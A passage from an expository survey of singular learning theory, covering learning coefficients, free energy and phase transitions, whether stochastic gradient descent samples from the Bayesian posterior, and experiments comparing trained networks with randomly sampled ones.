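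The theory starts by distinguishing regular models from singular ones, as *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines them. In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions, and near the best setting the loss curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. With enough data, the posterior is then close to a Gaussian. Neural networks are singular because of the symmetries and surplus weights described earlier. Their best settings can form curves or surfaces that cross one another, and no Gaussian fits the posterior there.

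Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance ε decreases, so more weights are nearly optimal. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the region of nearly optimal weights each time ε is halved.

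Take two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is x² + y², the weights within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is x²y², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and the near-optimal region is a cross along both axes. Its area is

V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The areas quickly become very different:

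| Tolerance ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 | about 10,000 |

The second loss, x²y², is the mean squared error of a tiny network that multiplies its input by x and then by y. Here the correct output is always zero, and the inputs have an average square of 1. If the correct output were the input itself, the best weights would form two smooth curves instead of a cross, and m would be 1. Together, the coefficient and multiplicity therefore depend on the task as well as the network.

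For a product of even powers such as x²ʲy²ᵏ, the coefficient is the smaller of 1/(2j) and 1/(2k), and the multiplicity is the number of weights that attain it. For example, the loss x²y⁴, which Lau and colleagues use, has a coefficient of 1/4. Real losses rarely have this form. But if a loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees a change of variables that gives it this form near any singular point. The change of variables may stretch or squeeze volumes, and the calculation must account for this. The calculation is usually too hard for a full network, and mathematicians have exact values for only a few kinds of model.

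A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, so its complexity depends only on the number of weights. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and can differ from one region to another. Smoothly reparameterising the weights leaves λ unchanged but can change ordinary measures of how flat a minimum is.

### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient determines how strongly the posterior favours a region. With n examples, weights whose loss is ε above the minimum make the data less probable by a factor of about e^(−nε). Only weights within roughly 1/n of the minimum therefore contribute much to the evidence. Their volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) apart from the logarithmic factor. If L is the average training loss per example at the best weights, the evidence is then roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Minus its logarithm, which physicists call the free energy, is

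F = nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + R

where R is a random amount whose distribution settles down as n grows. In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) ln n, which is the Occam factor again: the plausible range of each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The blog post *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* interprets the formula as a trade-off between inaccuracy and complexity.

Watanabe's proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one process, that the weights lie in a bounded region, and that the prior is smooth. It also assumes that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, which as stated does not cover ReLU units because they have a kink. Finally, it assumes a limit on how much the log-likelihood varies from example to example. This last condition holds if one of the hypotheses is the true process or if the model is regular, but it can fail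 when a model is both singular and misspecified, as a network trained on photographs or text probably is.

An analogous formula holds for each region of the weights separately, so it can be used to compare them. Suppose region A has an average loss 0.01 lower than region B, but a learning coefficient 5 higher. Ignoring the lesser terms, A has the larger share of the posterior once

0.01n > 5 ln n

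which happens at about 4,170 examples. The change is abrupt. With 4,000 examples the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of B, and with 4,400 they are about 8 to 1 in favour of A. With 10,000 they exceed 10²³ to 1. If the two regions had the same loss, B would stay ahead for ever, by a factor of n⁵.

The smaller terms can move the crossing point. For instance, if they put A another 5 units behind, A would not take over until about 4,730 examples.

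### Copy heads

Shifts of this kind may explain why networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) works out the posterior for one small part of a language model. In a transformer, an attention head combines weighted information from different positions in a text. A copy head puts nearly all the weight on the previous token. It is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit predicts B.

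Lavie and colleagues study a model with one layer and one attention head, whose task is to output the previous token at every position of a random sequence. They integrate over the weights to get a posterior over attention patterns, and show that two numbers describe most of it: how much the head attends evenly to the whole sequence, and how much it attends to the previous token. The prior and the data favour different values of these numbers, and the balance between them depends on the number of training sequences.

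The outcome also depends on the kind of attention. Standard transformers use softmax, which turns the head's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With softmax, the posterior has two competing peaks, one for nearly even attention and one for copying. At about 300 training sequences, the copying peak overtakes the other and the loss drops suddenly. For linear attention, which omits the softmax, the theory predicts that the head first learns to attend evenly to everything and then shifts gradually towards copying, with no second jump. With softmax, the required number of training sequences grows roughly as the sequence length times the square of its logarithm.

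Lavie and colleagues tested these predictions on networks sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and on networks trained with Adam, a popular relative of SGD. Both sets followed the predicted curves closely, although the sampled networks deviated for a while near the gradual shift in linear attention.

The agreement with Adam is somewhat less impressive for linear attention, because the comparison leaves out the runs that stopped at poorer solutions. With softmax attention, every run reached the predicted solution. The jump also occurs as the amount of data increases, with separate networks for each amount, so the theory does not directly predict a jump partway through a single training run. This matters because researchers first noticed induction heads appearing abruptly during training. The calculation also assumes a very wide model and strong noise in the training labels.

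### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early in a training run, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly begins to generalise. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking in networks that add numbers modulo a prime. With a prime of 53, for instance, 50 + 10 gives 7. They propose that the network first reaches a region of weights where it has memorised the examples, and later moves to one where it has learned the rule. Training loss is almost zero in both regions, so the posterior favours the second if it has the lower learning coefficient.

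Testing this requires an estimate of the coefficient in a trained network. The method of Lau and colleagues runs a Langevin sampler near the trained weights, with a term that pulls it back towards them and with the likelihood raised to the power 1/ln n. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

λ̂ is low when small disturbances hardly raise the loss. For the loss x² + y², and without the pull, the average excess loss is ln n / n, so λ̂ is 1, which is the correct value.

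Cullen and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way, on small batches, and used the sampler only to measure the coefficient. Over 100 random starts, the estimate rose to a peak while the networks were still failing on new examples. It then fell as test accuracy rose sharply, even though the estimate uses no test data and training accuracy barely changed. A standard measure of average curvature followed nearly the same path up to that point, but later rose again while the coefficient kept falling.

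The paper's exact formulas support this account less than the measurements do. For a prime of 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formula for a memorising solution gives a coefficient of at most 27,136, while the general formula for a solution that has learned the rule gives 80,896. The two are not strictly comparable, because the first assumes a frozen hidden layer. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may effectively use fewer units, which would lower the second figure. It would have to use fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 to fall below the first, and nobody has shown that it does. The claim that the generalising region has the lower coefficient therefore depends on the sampler's estimates, which assume that the network sits at a local minimum. That is doubtful in the middle of training.

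The free energy formula also does not explain the timing of grokking. It describes how the posterior changes as examples are added, whereas in grokking the examples stay the same and only the training continues. Cullen and colleagues explicitly use the theory to say which region is preferred, and leave the dynamics of training to explain when the switch happens.

### Large samples and finite networks

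Watanabe's formula may not apply to networks in use, because it concerns the limit of unlimited data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" and develops an alternative for finite samples. For an image classifier with 11.2 million weights and 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, the penalty for a regular model, (d/2) ln n, would be about 61 million. Guessing evenly among the classes would give a total log loss of only 115,000. Even with no training loss, the network would have higher evidence than guessing only if its learning coefficient were below about 10,600. The true coefficient may well be that low, but no theorem guarantees that 50,000 examples are enough for the formula to be accurate.

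Theories that assume infinite width have a similar problem, and experiments show how large the error can be. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks of 512 units on a task in which only a few of many inputs matter. The infinite-width theory leaves out feature learning altogether. A simple finite-width theory of the posterior roughly predicted how much data the networks needed before they began to pick out the relevant inputs, but it badly underestimated how fast they improved afterwards. After seeing this mismatch, Göring and colleagues gave the weights from each input their own adjustable variance, much as Neal had done, and the theory then matched the results. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, networks came closer to the infinite-width prediction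 as they grew wider, and the match was already good at large finite widths. Both groups trained with Langevin noise, so their results concern how well a theory describes the posterior, not ordinary training.

The best reply to the sceptic is to measure finite networks directly. Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, for which the exact coefficient is known. They then applied it to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated coefficient and a higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks ended with almost no training loss. The estimated coefficient can therefore distinguish finite networks that have similar training loss.

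That makes it a useful measurement, but it doesn't confirm the free energy formula at this scale or give a reason to expect SGD to end up where the posterior is largest. If the posterior alone determined the outcome, step size and batch size would not matter. Cullen and colleagues regard a full theoretical connection between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

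## Whether stochastic gradient descent samples from the posterior

SGD doesn't add noise as a Langevin sampler does, but its random batches make its gradients noisy. With a fixed step size, this noise can keep the weights moving around a minimum indefinitely. If the distribution of the weights matches the posterior, a trained network is effectively a draw from the posterior, and SGD favors the same weights as the posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this happens near a single minimum.

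### One weight near a minimum

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its average loss near the minimum is aw²/2, where a is the curvature. The gradient on the full training set is aw. On a random batch of B examples it is aw plus noise with variance s²/B, where s² is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. A step of size η changes the weight to

w − η(aw + noise) = (1 − ηa)w − η × noise

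If we repeat this from many starting points, each step multiplies the variance of the weight by (1 − ηa)² and adds η²s²/B. The variance v stops changing when the two effects balance:

v = (1 − ηa)² v + η²s²/B

v = ηs² / [aB(2 − ηa)] ≈ ηs²/(2aB)

The approximation holds when ηa is small.

On N examples the total loss is Naw²/2, so the posterior is proportional to e^(−Naw²/2). (Any prior enters as a penalty within the loss.) This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(Na). The two variances are equal when

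η = 2B/(Ns²)

The curvature cancels, so the step size at which SGD matches the posterior doesn't depend on it. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and s² = 1, that step size is 0.004. At a step size of 0.1, SGD's variance is 25 times too large, the same as that of a tempered posterior with a temperature of 25. Increasing the batch size to 2,500 would restore the match at that step size.

Doubling the training set halves the variance of the posterior, but SGD's variance stays the same unless the engineer changes the step size or the batch size. So even in the simplest case, SGD samples from the posterior only if someone tunes it to do so.

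In their calculation, Mandt and colleagues assume that the batch noise is Gaussian and equally strong throughout the region, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss curves upward in every direction around a minimum. In a linear regression on wine ratings, the spread they measured closely matched their prediction.

### Several weights

With several weights, each direction has its own curvature aᵢ and noise variance cᵢ. If curvature and noise have the same principal directions, SGD settles to a variance of ηcᵢ/(2aᵢB) in direction i, while the posterior variance is 1/(Naᵢ). A single step size can make the two variances equal in every direction only if cᵢ is the same in all directions.

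Batch noise is usually strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) explains that near a minimum, the covariance of the gradients is close to the matrix of curvatures. For linear regression, *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) calls proportionality between the two "a very natural assumption". If the gradient variance cᵢ equals the curvature aᵢ, SGD's variance is η/(2B) in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones.

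The table shows three directions, again with 50,000 examples and batches of 100. The variances are in millionths.

| Curvature and noise | Posterior | SGD, step size 0.004 | SGD, step size 0.0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 5.4 |

The last column uses the single step size that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior, the criterion used by Mandt and colleagues. That step size is 2B/N divided by the average noise variance. Even with this step size, SGD's distribution is 2.7 times too wide in the steepest direction and 37 times too narrow in the flattest.

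Researchers sometimes overlook this problem. Cullen and colleagues, for instance, describe SGD as sampling from a tempered posterior if the steps and batches are small and the noise varies slowly with the weights. Slow variation isn't enough, because the problem arises in the table even though the noise there doesn't vary with the weights at all.

Mandt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, modifying SGD to multiply each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance makes it sample the exact posterior. In the table, this gives the three directions step sizes of 0.0004, 0.004 and 0.04. But on a large network the covariance matrix, like the matrix in the Laplace approximation, is too big to use in full. They also show that a different modification, averaging the weights over each pass through the data, gives an optimal sampler under additional assumptions, with one independent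 sample per pass.

Measurements on a real network depart even further from the posterior. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small image classifier with about 137,000 weights on CIFAR-10 until it fitted every training image. They then ran SGD for 20 more passes at a fixed step size and measured the variance of the weights along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature. Among the most curved of these directions, the variance was about the same, matching the round cloud. Among the less curved ones, it fell roughly in proportion to the curvature, whereas the posterior's variance rises as the curvature falls.

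Kühn and Rosenow's explanation is that engineers normally shuffle the data and use each example once per pass, so the batch noise nearly cancels over a pass. In steep directions the weights respond before the noise cancels, but in flat directions they respond so slowly that most of it cancels before it moves them far. The weights were also still drifting steadily after 100 passes of training, and Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract this drift to make sense of the variances.

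### Flat directions and perfect fits

Large networks have many directions in which the loss doesn't curve at all. In those directions, the formula 1/(Na) would make the posterior infinitely wide, and only the prior limits its width. SGD may not move in such a direction. In the earlier two-weight model, for example, the difference a − b keeps its starting value however long training lasts.

Random starting weights can supply the missing spread. If the engineer draws them from the prior, then across many runs a − b has the prior's variance, which is also the posterior's. Batch noise contributes nothing to this match, and weight decay destroys it by shrinking a − b to zero in every run.

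A related problem is that SGD stops if a network reaches zero loss on every example, because every example's gradient is then zero too and batches add no noise. To test how this affects image classifiers, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (*SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, 2025) trained a narrow and a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at each of many fixed step sizes. They then estimated a temperature from how much the loss rose as the weights spread out.

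The narrow network, which could not fit all the images, settled at a positive temperature that rose with the step size. The wide network behaved similarly at step sizes between 0.001 and 0.01. At smaller step sizes, its loss and spread kept falling, and its temperature decayed towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that large language models usually resemble the narrow network here, because they have far too much training text to memorise. But the method compares SGD only with SGD at other step sizes. A positive temperature shows that the weights keep moving, but not whether their distribution has the same shape as the posterior.

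Errors in the labels also keep SGD's noise from vanishing. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks that only multiply their input by several matrices in turn. Without label errors, SGD's final distribution collapses to the single point that noiseless training reaches, but with them it is approximately proportional to e^(−loss/T), the form of a tempered posterior. That result treats each component of the learned function separately and assumes that the layers stay aligned and balanced during training. Experiments without these assumptions agreed with it qualitatively.

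### Schedules, optimisers and time

Engineers usually lower the step size η during training. The variance of SGD's iterates is proportional to η, so their distribution shrinks to a point as η approaches zero. A Langevin sampler avoids this because its added noise shrinks more slowly than its gradient steps.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, is less of an obstacle. Mandt and colleagues show that it changes the scale of the spread but not its shape. The common momentum setting of 0.9 makes the variance ten times as large at the same step size, so the one-weight example would match the posterior at a step size of 0.0004.

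Adam does change the shape. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives its final covariance near a quadratic minimum as

(η/2) Σ^(1/2) H⁻¹

where Σ is the noise covariance and H the matrix of curvatures. If the two are proportional, the variance in each direction is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature. In the three-direction example, suppose an engineer tunes Adam to match the posterior where the curvature is 1. It is then about three times too wide in the steepest direction and three times too narrow in the flattest, where SGD at 0.004 is out by a factor of ten. Adam is closer to the posterior but doesn't sample from it.

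All of these formulas describe where training ends up within one minimum if it runs for long enough. Moving between minima can take far longer, and it never happens without noise. Lavie and colleagues point out that taking the noise to zero and then the training time to infinity can give a different answer from taking the limits in the reverse order. The low-temperature posterior corresponds to taking the time limit first. A real training run, with little noise and a fixed number of steps, may be closer to taking the noise limit first.

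Stochastic gradient descent may also have no equilibrium. Corlouer and colleagues review work in which uneven noise and flat directions make the weights circulate around a minimum indefinitely. The long-run distribution of the weights can then be steady without being a tempered posterior for the training loss.

### Slowed diffusion

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to extend the theory to minima that aren't bowls. They start from how far the weights travel late in training. In an ordinary random walk, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so going twice as far takes four times as many steps. Trained networks usually move more slowly, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe the distance after t steps as

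R(t) ∝ t^(d/2λ)

where λ is the learning coefficient of the region and d, the spectral dimension, describes how fast SGD spreads into new settings of the weights. They compare the process to diffusion through a porous material, with the low-loss weights as the pores.

For TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, the exponent was 0.33, so going twice as far takes about eight times as many steps. For a larger model in the same family it was 0.49, close to the 0.5 of an ordinary random walk. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, it was 0.004, so the distance had practically stopped growing.

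The next step is to find where such motion settles. If the random motion within a region has the same strength D in every direction, and with the time units chosen suitably, the steady state is

p(w) ∝ e^(−L(w)/D)

where L is the average log loss. The likelihood of N examples is e^(−NL(w)), so the steady state is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(ND). With a flat prior, that is a tempered posterior with temperature ND. The slowed diffusion enters through D, which the theory sets to

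D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

Here ξ is the length scale over which the theory averages out small irregularities in the loss. Regions with different learning coefficients have different values of D, so SGD can give some regions more weight than the posterior does. In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's interpretation, this happens because SGD can't easily reach every region that the posterior includes.

The theory assumes large batches, small steps, plain SGD and at least an approximate steady state. Its most doubtful assumption is that one number can describe the noise in all directions. The supporting proof states that batch noise is proportional to the curvature and shows that its covariance comes arbitrarily close to that of noise equally strong in all directions as steps shrink or batches grow, but both covariances go to zero in that limit. If the noise is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another,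 halving the step size leaves that ratio unchanged, and the ratio distorts the spread in the earlier table.

In experiments on six language and image models, the power law fitted the distances with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimate d from the same distances, so any error in the learning coefficient λ would change the estimate of d rather than worsen the fit. The good fit therefore supports slow, power-law motion but doesn't test whether λ controls it. When they trained with Adam, one of the three language models moved slightly faster than a random walk, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that the theory is incomplete for such optimisers.

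They also compared SGD with a posterior directly, on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points, from 500 random starts, and discarded the runs that didn't converge. To approximate the posterior, they ran Langevin samplers from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest learning coefficients. Then they grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share that each method put in each cluster. Before any correction, SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the theory's correction for temperature, with ξ set to 0.5, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares was only 0.009.

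The agreement is close, but the test was lenient. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the value of ξ that made theory and SGD agree best. Because the samplers started from SGD's solutions, they were also unlikely to find any part of the posterior that SGD had missed. The experiment shows that, on a small problem, a tempered posterior can describe how SGD divides its runs among the regions it reaches. It is still unknown whether a tempered posterior describes large networks or regions SGD seldom reaches.

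### Motion along the set of minima

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, instead assumes idealised noise, equally strong in every direction as in a Langevin sampler, and allows the loss to be any analytic function whose minimum value is zero. Larsson starts the weights at a minimum and studies how they move as the noise becomes weak compared with the gradient. The loss can't rise much, so the weights wander along the set of minima.

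The loss x²y⁴, for example, is zero along both axes. When the weights are on the y-axis at height y, noise makes x vary a little, with a typical width proportional to 1/y². The valley is therefore four times as wide at y = 0.5 as at y = 1. The weights tend to drift randomly towards the wider part, and in Larsson's units the average pull towards y = 0 is 2/y. This pull is 2 at y = 1 and 20 at y = 0.1, and it grows without limit as y approaches 0.

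The weights therefore reach the x-axis, and the calculation suggests that they can't leave it. The learning coefficient is 1/4 there, compared with 1/2 on the rest of the y-axis, so the weights have moved to a more degenerate set of minima. On the x-axis, the pull towards the origin is only 1/(2x), which is too weak to hold the weights at the origin, so they keep moving along the axis. The minima of the loss x²y² also form a cross, but there the pull along each arm is one over the distance to the centre, and the weights reach the centre and stay. The learning coefficient at the centre is the same as on the arms, but the multiplicity is higher.

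For the general case, Larsson's theorem divides the set of minima into pieces on which the learning coefficient and multiplicity are constant. On each piece, the Dirichlet form, which determines the random motion, converges to a limit as the noise weakens. That limit defines a continuous random motion on the piece. Within the region under study, a path of this motion can leave its piece only by reaching a more degenerate one.

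Larsson doesn't prove that the Langevin paths themselves converge to this motion, or that the motions on separate pieces join into one process. If both hold, the weights should descend through increasingly degenerate minima to the most degenerate piece they can reach without climbing. A posterior, however, can favour a region that no path along the minima reaches. The theorem also concerns the loss on one fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory uses the expected loss as the number of examples grows. Connecting the two is an open problem, and neither theory covers ReLU units in its current form.

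Even if the paths do converge, the motion is slow, taking on the order of 1/η² steps under Larsson's scaling, or a million at a step size η of 0.001. The theorem still holds with weight decay, which gives the weights an extra pull towards zero.

Larsson's method doesn't directly extend to realistic noise, which follows the curvature. This can matter a lot, for example in the network that multiplies its input by x and then by y. Suppose the correct outputs are zero, the labels have random errors of variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. On the x-axis, the curvature and the noise in the y direction are both x². SGD therefore gives y the same variance, η/(2B), all along the axis, even though the valley is wider near the centre. The average pull towards the centre is η²x/(2B) per step, which weakens as x shrinks. With a step size of 0.1 and batches of 100, x halves about every 14,000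 steps. If the noise were instead equally strong in every direction and gave the same pull at x = 1, the pull at x = 0.1 would be 100 times as strong. If the labels contain no errors, SGD has no noise on the axis and stays wherever it first lands.

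## Experiments comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones

Theories of where SGD settles rely on idealised noise and on training runs long enough to reach a steady state. A more direct test, which needs neither, is to compare networks trained by SGD with randomly sampled ones. Researchers repeatedly draw a network's weights at random and keep only the networks that label every training example correctly, then compare these with networks that SGD trained on the same examples. This sampling procedure, called guess and check, uses no gradients, so any success the sampled networks have on new examples must come from the network's design and the distribution of the random weights.

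### Why guess and check is Bayesian

The networks that pass the check are exact draws from a posterior. The prior is the distribution of the random weights, and the likelihood is all-or-nothing: 1 for weights that fit every training label and 0 for all others. Bayes' rule then becomes

p(w | D) = p(w) / P(D) if w fits D, and 0 otherwise

where the evidence P(D) is again the chance that random weights fit. Discarding the failed draws gives the same result, since it leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

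For example, suppose the training data for the earlier unit with two inputs, each −1 or 1, are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled "yes". Four of the 16 functions fit these data. Two of them, "always yes" and "copy the first input", have a prior probability of 10.8% each, and the other two have 4.4% each, so about 30% of random draws fit. Among those draws, the first two functions make up 35.5% each and the other two 14.5% each. If random weights produced every function equally often, each of the four would make up 25%.

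The volume hypothesis predicts that most randomly sampled networks that fit the training data will generalise well. Testing this by guess and check quickly becomes impractical, because finding each such network takes 1/P(D) draws on average, where P(D) is the probability that a random network fits the data. If random networks assigned labels by coin toss in a two-class problem, fitting 32 examples would take about 4.3 billion draws on average, and each further example would double that number.

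### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test that compared whole functions rather than just accuracy. For each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random initial weights, usually stopping each run as soon as the network labelled every training example correctly. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images.

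The researchers identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, treating each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible sets of answers as a different function. They estimated the probability that SGD finds a function from the share of training runs that ended at it. Sampling random networks until one fit all 10,000 training images was infeasible, so they estimated the posterior from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network of the same design, and drew a million functions from it.

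The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the draws from the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both samples. Their probabilities under SGD and the posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a posterior probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Idealised gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, matched SGD less well, and the functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's runs. The posterior also correlated well with training for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several optimisers related to SGD.

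Mingard and colleagues suggest that the match arises because functions differ in volume by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training probably reaches a larger one from more starting points. An optimiser would need an enormous bias towards small-volume functions to reverse this effect. If this explanation is right, the match should weaken when functions differ less in posterior probability, and it did when they randomised 20% of the training labels. Functions that appeared in both samples then made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. The trained networks' average test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

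The optimiser's settings also mattered. With Adam, the average test error was 1.13% for batches of 32 and 2.67% for batches of 512. The posterior alone can't explain that difference. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior determines the result "to first order", and that tuning the optimiser makes smaller changes that still matter in practice.

The evidence has several limits. All the tasks had two classes, and the networks were wide enough for the Gaussian process to approximate them reasonably well, which it may not do for narrow networks. The posterior was also approximate because the calculation for squared error used a Gaussian likelihood instead of the all-or-nothing one, and the calculation for log loss needed a further approximation.

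The match is also less surprising than it might seem with 10³⁰ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Any good classifier gets most of these images right. Two methods that misclassify the same few images about equally often will therefore agree on which functions are common, even if their networks would differ on other kinds of input.

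### Sixteen handwritten digits

In 2022 Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on ordinary finite networks. They reported that the networks it found generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, proposed the volume hypothesis, and concluded that SGD's own bias is secondary. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of that result to the choice of starting weights.

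They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks trained by SGD and 2,000 found by guess and check, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the guess-and-check networks 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, the SGD average rose to 96.3%, while the guess-and-check average did not improve.

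The scale of the weights affects only SGD. In these ReLU networks, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs without changing which is highest, so it doesn't affect whether a network passes the check. But log loss depends on the size of the outputs. If the correct label's output is ahead by 1, the gradient with respect to that lead is 0.27. If larger weights raise the lead to 10, the gradient is 0.00005. Therefore, with large starting weights, SGD almost stops once the labels are right, often while the boundary between the classes is still close to some training images.

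Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD therefore moves away from the typical network that fits the data, at least with so few images.

Some of SGD's lead could come from the loss rather than from how SGD searches. The all-or-nothing likelihood is the same for a network that barely fits the data and one that fits with a wide margin, whereas log loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Peleg and Hein partly controlled for this by stopping SGD after a single pass through the data, when its margins were similar to those of the random networks. Among networks with similar margins, those trained with SGD still did better on average.

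Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of three kinds of network, using at most 32 training images from two classes. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width barely helped guess and check. With extra layers, networks found by guess and check generalised worse, and those trained with SGD generalised worse or no better. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

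### Width and depth in a solvable case

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about width and depth in a simpler problem. The learner must recover a hidden matrix (a grid of numbers) from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. This is possible only because the matrix has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. The "network" is a product of several weight matrices, optionally with a non-linear function between them.

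Alexander and colleagues' first theorem covers networks with activation functions such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, and networks with no non-linear function. As the network gets wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. But gradient descent is known to generalise well on this problem. They believe this is the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

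A two-by-two matrix shows what goes wrong. Suppose three entries are known to be 1. If the matrix has rank one, each row is a multiple of the other, so the fourth entry must also be 1. But in a very wide network with random weights, the four entries become independent Gaussian numbers, as Neal's result on wide networks would suggest. The three known entries then contain no information about the fourth, so guess and check fills it in at random.

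The second theorem covers linear networks with a Gaussian prior, rescaled so that the product of the weight matrices keeps the same overall size. As the network gets deeper, guess and check improves until it generalises perfectly. This happens because multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a nearly rank-one matrix, so a deep network's prior already gives more probability to the kind of solution the task requires.

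The width result fits what Peleg and Hein found, but the depth result is the opposite of theirs. Their image problem is very different from this matrix problem, and a prior that favours low rank need not help with recognising digits. The first theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks either.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

Guess and check is infeasible with hundreds of examples, but the volume hypothesis concerns only each network's training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with those accuracies. If nearly all the settings with perfect training accuracy have about the same test accuracy, guess and check will almost always return a network with about that test accuracy. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy, can estimate g(A, Q).

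Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1, so the number of settings is finite. The algorithm starts from some setting of the weights, with an estimate of g = 1 for every pair of accuracies and a factor f of about 2.72. It then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise go back to the old weights.
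3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by f, and add one to that pair's count of visits.
4. Check from time to time whether the visits are spread evenly, for example whether every pair has at least 80% of the average number. If so, reset the counts to zero and replace f by its square root.

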